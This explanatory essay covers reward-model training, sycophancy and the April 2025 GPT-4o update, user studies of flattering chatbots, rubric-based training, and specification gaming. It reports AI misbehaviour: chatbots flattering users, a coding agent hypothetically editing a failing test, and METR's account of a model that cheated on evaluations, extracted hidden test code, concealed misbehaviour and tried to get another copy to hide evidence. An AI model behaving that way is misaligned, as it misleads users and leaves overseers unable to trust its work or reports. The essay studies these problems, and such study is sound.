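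In the standard version of this method, the rating comes from a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human judgements how to score the first one's answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives the answers scores *a* and *b*, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into a prediction:

chance that people prefer the first answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*))

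where *e* is about 2.718. If the scores are 2 and 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + *e*^−1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%.

The reward model's error on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer people chose. In this example the error is 0.31 if they chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total error. Only the gap between scores affects the prediction, so scores of 12 and 11 would also predict 73%. The scores therefore rank answers to a prompt without showing whether any of them is good enough.

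The chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective, which in words is

average score − *β* × distance from the starting model

The distance grows as the chatbot's probability of giving each answer moves away from what it was before this stage. Developers include this penalty because the reward model learned only from the kinds of answers people compared, so its scores are less reliable for answers unlike those.

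Suppose the starting model would give the two answers above equally often, and *β* is 1.

| How often the chatbot gives the first answer | Average score | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 73% | 1.73 | 0.11 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 |

The middle row is the best the chatbot can do. In general, training multiplies the starting odds between two answers by *e*^(score gap / *β*), so a smaller *β* moves the chatbot further towards the higher-scoring answer.

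This can turn a mild preference into a near-constant habit. Suppose people compare pairs of equally accurate answers, one of which praises them, and pick the one with praise 60% of the time. The reward model then scores praise log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points higher. If *β* is 0.1, the odds of praise rise from even to about 58 to 1, so the chatbot praises users 98% of the time, although people chose the answer without praise in 40% of comparisons. Researchers call excessive flattery or agreement *sycophancy*.

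A single score also averages the preferences of people who want different things. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues from a mathematical model that this kind of training helps when the goal is stable and the reward measures it well. When users' goals vary, committing to one set of weights makes the chatbot less adaptable, and training can magnify any error in the reward.

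### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, users' saved memories and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

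A new signal can do this even if the main one stays the same, just as a heavier weight on comments can change which post comes first in a social feed. OpenAI didn't disclose its weights. It had good reason to want the extra signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because, as with a video survey, people may respond too early, before they have tried the advice.

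OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares a new version given to a small share of users with the existing one, and those users seemed to like the update. Some of the experts who test each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no pre-launch test for it.

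OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable measurements and a few experts' unease. It released the update because users had responded well, and later said that releasing it was "the wrong call". By Sunday the model's behaviour was clearly a problem. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

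OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It didn't explain how it would measure this. YouTube's measure of "long-term satisfaction" was much narrower than its name, so the phrase alone is little assurance. In its second account, OpenAI made a more useful commitment to block a launch over problems such as unreliability or a bad personality, even when the A/B tests look good.

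Both accounts come from the company, which called its explanation of the cause an early assessment and published no test results. Outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal rather than the other changes.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer at fault in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

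They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them. On a seven-point scale, those with the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received flattering answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

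The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap may come from people who felt guilty after a chatbot condemned them. They didn't include a neutral chatbot because they had found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

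*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) found a similar pattern in political conversations. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief chats with a flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chats with a disagreeable one made them less so. People considered the flattering chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. Their views changed mainly because of one-sided facts, whereas they enjoyed the chats because they felt validated. A chatbot might therefore be able to give both sides and still be pleasant.

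*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that one-sided evidence can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. If a chatbot picks examples that fit the user's theory, and the user takes them for a fair sample, each example raises the user's confidence without providing any new information about the truth.

A player in a hypothetical game sees 2, 4, 6 and has to guess the rule. The player thinks two rules are equally likely: "even numbers rising by two", which allows ten sequences, and "any even numbers", which allows those ten plus thirty more. A sequence that fits both rules has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up under the first and 1 in 40 under the second, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of the first rule by four. After a chatbot shows three such examples, the odds are 64 to 1 in favour of the first rule, even if the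 second is correct. If the chatbot had instead drawn three sequences at random from the second rule, the chance that all three fitted the first would be only 1 in 64.

Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a game like this with chatbots based on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Among those who gave a final answer, 29.5% of people who saw random sequences found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the ordinary chatbot. People whose chatbot was told to praise their thinking did no worse, at 11.8%, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than the compliments.

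Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the main evidence on the other side. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their choice after talking to an ordinary chatbot, a more flattering one or none. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer. The more flattering chatbot weakened the effect but didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot.

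Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people apart. The likely explanation for the result is that even a biased adviser mentions things people hadn't considered. The study is the only one of these four known to have covered such a wide range of decisions and compared a chatbot with no chatbot, so it is the best guide to whether ordinary AI advice does harm on balance. But it doesn't rule out the harm that Cheng and colleagues describe, because people probably have less pride at stake in an investment exercise than in a quarrel with a friend.

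### Whether people prefer it

Most of these studies also recorded which chatbot people liked. Two other papers did too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reported five studies with 3,075 people. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective chatbot, an ordinary one and two that flattered people to different degrees.

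| Study | What people compared with flattery | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A chatbot that condemned their actions | Flattery, with quality ratings 9% higher and intention to return 13% higher in the live chats |
| *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* | A chatbot that challenged their political views | Flattery |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral chatbot and a challenging one | Flattery, chosen by 54.6% of 500 people |
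| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot | The ordinary one, rated more useful and enjoyable |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | An ordinary chatbot and an objective one | The ordinary one had the highest average satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), and the objective one the lowest satisfaction (3.76) |

People preferred flattering chatbots to critical or neutral ones, but not to the chatbots they already use. Conlon and Schwardmann find this reassuring because it gives companies no reason to make their products more flattering. But ordinary chatbots already favour the user's side, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that these chatbots may offer close to the level of validation people like best, as we would expect from training on approval. The preference for ordinary chatbots therefore doesn't show that these chatbots flatter people the right amount.

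Approval also combines different reasons for liking an answer, and a thumbs-up doesn't record which one applied. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people who chose the flattering chatbot were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. By the end, those with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral chatbot, though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, but a company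 that looked only at ratings of individual answers would miss it.

OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode partly by promising users a choice of personalities, since one default can't suit 500 million people a week. That would help users who want blunt criticism, but Ibrahim and colleagues' evidence suggests that many others would choose to be flattered.

### Writing the goal down

The main alternative is to describe a good answer in prose and have a model judge answers against that description. The training can stay mathematically the same, with the model replacing the people who compare answers.

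In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its chatbot, Claude. It is about 23,000 words long and generally relies more on explanation and judgement than on fixed rules. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to help produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

The constitution asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering just one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. Claude should also consider the purpose behind a request and the standards a person wouldn't think to mention. A programmer who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices without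 necessarily fixing them.

This is a direct attempt to deal with underspecification, which thumbs-up ratings can't do. The constitution also tells Claude not to flatter people and to encourage reliance only where they would endorse it on reflection. Both instructions put considered preferences ahead of impulsive ones.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the spec had "an entire section" on the subject. The written goal didn't help because the reward signals favoured sycophancy and OpenAI didn't test whether the model complied before launch.

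A *rubric* uses the written goal more directly in training by giving each request its own checklist. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan and colleagues generated a checklist from each instruction, had an AI judge and small programs check the answers, and trained a model on the combined scores. Of the methods they compared, only this one improved the model on all five benchmarks. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train models on medical and scientific questions, and got better results than when a judge gave each answer only an overall mark. However, their medical benchmark also grades answers with rubrics, so the test partly rewarded the skill they had trained.

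### Who decides whether an answer complies

Critics can object that a written principle only moves the vagueness, because somebody or something still has to interpret it. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan, and the rubric has three items. An evasive answer says competition could be a problem, but not for someone so talented.

| Item | Weight | Frank answer | Evasive answer, strict judge | Evasive answer, lenient judge |
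|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies a serious risk | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Suggests a specific change | 2 | yes | no | no |
| Acknowledges a real strength | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Share of points earned | | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

Both judges apply the same text, but under the lenient one the chatbot learns that it can mention a risk and immediately dismiss it.

Real AI judges also have trouble with fine distinctions. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify answers in their study of 11 models. Compared with people's labels, its labels were highly reliable on whether an answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done, but unreliable on whether an answer endorsed it implicitly or was merely neutral. This matters because a lot of flattery is implicit. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used scenarios in which written principles conflict.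 Models that were supposed to follow the same specification often responded differently, and AI judges disagreed about which responses complied.

Wang and colleagues add that a chatbot trained by an AI judge can pick up the judge's blind spots and learn to pander to it. If the judge was trained on human approval, it may favour flattering answers, as people do.

Applying a written principle still takes interpretation, as the objection says, but so does comparing two answers. A person who picks one of them applies some private idea of helpfulness, and the data records only the choice. Outsiders can at least read a written principle and argue with it, and a rubric also shows which item an answer failed. The drawback is that a single judge tends to make the same mistake throughout the training data, whereas the quirks of many people partly cancel out.

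Developers can reduce that problem by comparing the judge's decisions with those of several people and rewriting the items they disagree on. This is easiest for requirements such as a word limit. It is much harder for a rule against undeserved praise, because a judge can't apply it to the business plan without working out whether the plan is good.

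## AI agents that follow the words and miss the intent

An AI agent carries out a user's request by editing files, running programs or sending messages. People worried that machines would follow instructions too literally long before these agents existed.

### Genies and bottle factories

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener compared automatic machines to the literal-minded magic of folk tales. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives that sum from his son's employer as consolation for the son's death in the factory machinery. In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

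Wiener worried partly that a fast machine may finish its work before its owner knows enough to intervene. Someone who gives a vague order to a person can usually step in when the work starts to go wrong, but the owner of a fast machine has to make sure at the start that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky explains why it is so hard to give a machine a goal that captures what we intend. He imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that brings about a chosen outcome by resetting time until it happens. The device doesn't understand English, so a user whose mother is inside a burning building has to identify her with a photo and ask for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which fits the request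 but doesn't save her.

The user could forbid explosions, but then the mother might fall from a window and break her neck. The user also cares whether she is burned, how frightened she is and, to a lesser extent, whether the family dog survives, and the list would never end. People don't notice how much a request leaves out because they never consider plans they would find appalling. A neighbour who agreed to get the mother out wouldn't think of blowing up the building, so the user doesn't think to rule it out. Yudkowsky concludes that the only safe genie is one that shares all the user's standards of judgement, and that such a genie would hardly need to hear the wish.

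A real AI agent made a similar, much less serious mistake in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent learned to play by reinforcement learning. The designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but DeepMind (2020) explains that it was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course and learned to circle, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. The Manhattan Institute adds that it did this in a sheltered lagoon with three targets, and that the game doesn't require players to cross the finish line to win. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but kept collecting points.

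The boat agent was trained only on a score, so it could not have learned what people mean by a race. Researchers later proposed that such an agent should treat its score as evidence of what the designers wanted, an approach called inverse reward design.

### The intention, the prompt and the test

Today's agents take tasks in ordinary language, and they have learned from a vast amount of text what people usually mean. But a prompt can still leave out part of what the user means, and the test used to judge the agent's success can leave out more.

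Suppose an online shop charges the wrong price when customers use discount codes. The owner wants every customer to pay the right price and tells a coding agent, "Make the failing discount test pass." The test checks only that a single order, a £100 item with 10% off, is priced at £90.

| What the agent does | Passes the test | Follows the words | Does what the owner meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the discount calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
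| Adds a rule that a £100 item with 10% off costs £90 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edits the test so that it accepts the wrong price | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Corrects the calculation and redesigns the checkout page | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the first agent has fixed the program as the owner intended, but the others pass the test too. The test could also be wrong. If somebody had mistyped the expected price as £80, an agent that corrected the calculation would fail, and one that passed would undercharge customers.

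The owner could add more prices to the test to catch the special rule, and could forbid the agent to edit the test. Neither change would prevent the unwanted redesign. These fixes resemble the attempts to patch the wish in Yudkowsky's story, but the shop owner has two advantages, since the agent has read a great deal about what programmers normally want and can ask the owner questions.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes the same defect in a faulty reward and an incomplete prompt. Each leaves a gap between what somebody specified and what they meant, and the easiest plan that meets the specification may be one the user would have rejected. Researchers call exploiting such gaps *reward hacking*. It can happen even in mathematics, where the rules are unusually precise. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan,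 Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) mentions AI systems that produce a formally valid proof by altering the axioms or definitions, and so prove something other than what the mathematician meant.

Training can make this worse. If developers reward an agent whenever its code passes the tests, the special rule earns as much reward as the real correction and may take less work. The agent could then learn to take shortcuts even when the prompt is clear.

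### Eleven hours or 270

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that it couldn't reliably measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR was trying to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent runs.

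According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so evaluators can estimate the horizon by fitting a curve such as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person would need, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

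METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

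The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. An invented example with ten attempts at each of three tasks shows how this can happen.

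| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 83% | 90% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If cheating counts as failure, the horizon is 4 hours. If the evaluators discard the cheating, it is 16 hours, but that figure depends on only two attempts at the longest task. If cheating counts as success, the model's success rate never falls to 50%, so the evaluators would have to guess how it would do on longer tasks than they have. METR had similar trouble. Discarding the cheating left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours is far outside the range its tasks can measure.

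METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is sensible for anyone who wants to know how much work they can rely on the model to do. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have completed some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting cheating as success has the opposite fault, because it credits the model with work it didn't do.

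METR instead judged the model's abilities from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that it was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. Transformer notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

METR also believes that the wording of the task and other prompts in the evaluation can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might find a different rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

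### When an agent should ask

METR's model broke rules, but an agent can also fail because the user left something out. It then has to guess or ask. Suppose the answer to a question would settle the matter. Asking is worthwhile if

chance of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

An agent that doesn't know whether to sort a list by name or date might guess wrong half the time. If the user can fix the order in a minute, guessing loses an average of 30 seconds, so the agent shouldn't ask a question that takes two minutes to answer. If the agent has a 5% chance of deleting the wrong database, and restoring it would take 40 hours, going ahead without asking loses an average of two hours, so it should ask.

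A wrong guess does the most damage when an agent has access to running systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes an experiment with unsupervised agents on DevOps, the work of deploying and maintaining software. It uses 69 families of tasks, each with 32 versions of the instruction, which makes 2,208 prompts for each of five combinations of model and agent software. If a user asks an agent to restart "the server", the agent could restart the wrong one, which is classed as "wrong target", or restart the right one but also change settings that other servers share, which is classed as "overscope". The experiment also distinguishes agents that ask a question from those that refuse, put the task off or stop without a useful explanation. This is sensible because an agent that merely stops hasn't helped the user clarify anything.

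Researchers often test whether agents ask for clarification by removing something from a clear task. *ClarEval* (2026) has a language model rewrite coding problems by leaving out necessary constraints or replacing precise terms with vague ones. Another prompt is used to list the missing details with their answers, such as "sort order" paired with "descending", so the researchers know which question a good agent should ask. But the agent is instructed to ask whenever a task is ambiguous or lacks critical details, so an agent could do well on this test and still guess when it hasn't been given that instruction.

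*CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods which rely on the model's own judgement to decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, has the model write several programs from the same request and asks about the points where they behave differently. Different behaviour probably means the request left something open. But some of the differences concern details the user doesn't care about, so ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions.

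CONTRA also looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does, but it screens them first and uses each answer to decide whether to ask another. The researchers tested it with agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it had the highest F1 score of the methods they compared. F1 is a standard score that falls when a method misses things it should find or produces things it shouldn't.

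Counting the questions an agent asks can be misleading. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to judge when a question is worth asking and tests them on IN3, a set of instructions, some vague and some complete. The trained agent asked questions on 85.6% of the vague instructions, more than any of the other methods shown. It also decided correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. The second figure matters more, because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first. If half the instructions were complete, that agent would be right only 50% of the time, and CLEAT's agent would have asked needless questions on roughly 18% of the complete ones.

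Asking more questions doesn't always improve an agent's work. *Asking What Matters* (2026) has agents question a simulated user before they start a software task. As the number of questions rose, performance often levelled off or fell, while the burden on the user grew. A question helps only if the answer affects the task and the user is likely to know it. Someone who reports that an app crashes can describe what they were doing at the time, but probably can't identify the faulty code. Asking them to identify it wastes their time, and a confident wrong answer could mislead the agent.

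*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests agents on larger jobs, in which they build new software for a client who has given incomplete requirements. It sets the same 100 tasks for nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. After an agent has questioned the client, the researchers score both its answers to questions about the requirements and its software, which must pass every acceptance test. Comparing the two results helps distinguish an agent that never found out what the client wanted from one that gave the right answer about a requirement but wrote code that failed the matching test.

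One weakness of the design is that GPT-5.6 Luna plays both the client and the judge and is also one of the nine models being compared. Language models tended to prefer their own writing when they compared résumés, so the experiment would be worth repeating with another judge. Simulated clients also reply at once and keep answering questions when a real client might lose patience. Experiments with them can therefore count the questions but can't show when people would give up and do the job themselves.

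### Understanding a goal and acting on it

Asking helps when an agent lacks information. Researchers disagree about how much of the older problem remains once an agent has that information and can understand it.

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made part of the problem easier. The essay addresses Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It separates two tasks: specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and building an AI that tries to bring about the outcomes this function favours.

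Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers had described both tasks as hard. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he said that *Fantasia* gave a fairly realistic picture of AI in the scene where Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods a room because he told it to fill a cauldron.

GPT-4 then gave reasonable answers to moral questions and generally did what people meant when they asked for something. Barnett concluded that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. The model would also have to be willing to answer honestly, because an AI could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing.

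A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his claim more simply. He said that many people around 2015 had expected an AI to pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, and that language models typically don't behave that way. This claim was narrower than many readers had thought. He had not argued that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand them. In 2026, Rehan and colleagues still wrote that AI systems pursue imprecise goals "with strict literalism", which describes the boat more accurately than it describes a chatbot.

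In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his essay on wishes, saying that the Outcome Pump was not an AI and that the essay was about how complicated human values are, not what an AI could understand or predict. That complexity matters because an AI's goals have to capture all of it. On this view, GPT-4's good answers are weak evidence about its goals, because an AI, like a fraudster, can understand what people want without aiming to provide it.

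MIRI's defenders add that ordinary training is better at correcting beliefs than goals. A model with false beliefs about chemistry will make mistakes in chemistry, which training can reduce. But a model that aims to pass tests and a model that aims to fix programs may score the same until a task lets them pass the test without fixing the program.

They also compare asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a wise friend, whose advice helps only if the caller follows it. Barnett's side can answer that the adviser and the caller are now the same model, so its understanding of what people want is available whenever it decides what to do. The two sides still disagree about how strongly that understanding influences the decision.

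Barnett seems to have been right about everyday requests. Users can rely on a coding agent to fill in most of what they leave out, so they don't have to list every disaster it should avoid. Developers can also explain in ordinary prose how to interpret a request, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution, though such an explanation would have been useless for the boat.

But the cheating that METR found is hard to explain as literal-mindedness, because the task had disallowed some of the strategies. METR also concluded, from its own observations and incidents reported by OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour. In some incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. A model that had misunderstood the rules would have no reason to hide anything. This supports the reply to Barnett, since a model can apparently represent what people want well enough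 to work around it.

Cheating doesn't show that the model has a lasting goal of its own. Training that rewards passing tests could produce a habit of taking shortcuts, and perhaps of hiding them, without any larger aim. Unclear rules may also cause some of the cheating, since the wording of a task can affect how often it happens. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to catch, but warned that a future model that appears to misbehave less might only have learned to avoid detection.

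An AI might be safe even if its motives don't match a person's. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* compares such an AI to image recognition models, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be relied on for many purposes. The same might be true of an AI with strange motives. The essay takes a more optimistic view than Yudkowsky and Soares do, but still describes relying on such an AI as extremely dangerous once it is smarter than people.

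Researchers could test the disagreement in particular cases by asking a model, in a separate conversation, whether the user would accept its shortcut. For example, they could ask the model that added a special rule for £100 items whether the shop owner would be satisfied with that rule. If it answers yes, it has misunderstood the task, and a fuller prompt or a clarifying question might have helped. If it answers no, a better explanation is unlikely to be enough, and developers would have to look at what its training rewarded.

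## Why maximising an incomplete objective can backfire

METR caught a coding agent breaking rules to raise its score. A machine can also do harm while following every rule, by maximising an objective that leaves out something people care about. Mathematical models can show what conditions this requires and which remedies could work, but not how often it happens.

### Ten hours to divide

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who relies on a robot to improve the world. The person cares about several things and always wants more of each. These things compete for limited resources, so the robot eventually can't increase one without reducing another. The person can't list them all, so the robot's objective includes only some of them. The robot changes the world step by step until the objective is as high as it can go.

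Suppose a helpline divides ten hours of staff time each day between answering new calls (*a* hours) and fixing the problems callers report (*b* hours). The true value of the service is ln *a* + ln *b*, but the objective counts only *a*. The natural logarithm, ln, grows more and more slowly, so each extra hour on a task adds less value than the one before.

| Hours answering (*a*) | Hours fixing (*b*) | Objective | True value |
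|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |

The first move helps because the helpline was neglecting its calls. At the starting point, extra time is worth 1/2 per hour on calls and 1/8 on repairs. The two are equal at (5, 5). By (9, 1), extra time is worth 1/9 per hour on calls and 1 on repairs, so every further shift towards calls lowers the true value. The true value is −4.6 when *b* is 0.001, and it falls without limit as *b* approaches zero.

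The objective rises at every step, so a manager who watched only that number couldn't tell the helpful move from the harmful ones. A short trial that ended at (5, 5) would have been a real success.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can happen whichever things the objective counts, as long as it omits at least one. For any level of value, however low, maximising the objective will eventually bring the true value down to that level if an omitted thing can fall far enough. This holds whatever method the robot uses.

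The proof requires that, for every level *u*, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least *u* is *compact* (closed and bounded). Loosely, changing the world too much in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, as in the helpline, are one common reason for this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without this condition some incomplete objectives are not guaranteed to cause unlimited harm.

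### When it does no harm

The theorem depends on strong assumptions, and changing the helpline slightly can greatly reduce or remove the problem. If a rule reserved four hours a day for repairs, the robot would stop at (6, 4), where the true value is 3.18, slightly below the best possible 3.22 but well above the starting point.

Without diminishing returns, the harm may never occur. If the true value were 2*a* + *b*, it would rise from 12 at (2, 8) to 19 at (9, 1), and moving every hour to calls would be right. An incomplete objective is also harmless while there are spare resources, because the robot can increase what it counts without taking anything from the rest. Watch time and satisfaction both rose in Kuaishou's questionnaire experiment, as we would expect from a platform that hasn't yet reached the point where they conflict.

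Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content feed with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best mix gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If none of them can go below zero, maximising an objective that counts only the first two raises both to about 7.1 and reduces the others to zero. The total falls to about 14.1, which is a substantial but limited loss.

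The theorem also doesn't cover errors that exist before optimisation starts. For example, the hospital tool underestimated Black patients' needs from its first prediction.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to have the robot leave unchanged everything the objective doesn't mention. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, provided the objective correctly values the things it does mention. But such a robot is hard to build, because it would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

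The other is to keep changing the objective. At (2, 8) the manager would count calls, because they are worth most there. If the helpline reached (7, 3), the manager would count repairs instead. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A wasteful robot could give up many repairs for a tiny gain in calls, and in the worst case the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

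Combining the two remedies can even lead to the best possible state. At each stage, the objective would include the things with the highest and lowest marginal value, and the robot would hold everything else fixed.

Changing the objective works only if somebody can see what is getting worse. Facebook made that harder by judging fixes partly by the score they were meant to correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that when developers repeatedly update a language model and the system that grades it, the updates may leave both with the same blind spots instead of removing them. This is part of their Proxy Compression Hypothesis, a proposed explanation that has not been proved.

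### Four ways to miss the goal

Competition for resources is only one reason maximising a measure can go wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects for luck and error | A basketball team picks players by height alone |
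| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | Acting on the measure changes or bypasses its link to the goal | A teacher raises pupils' marks by altering them |
| Adversarial | Somebody with a different aim exploits the measure | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |
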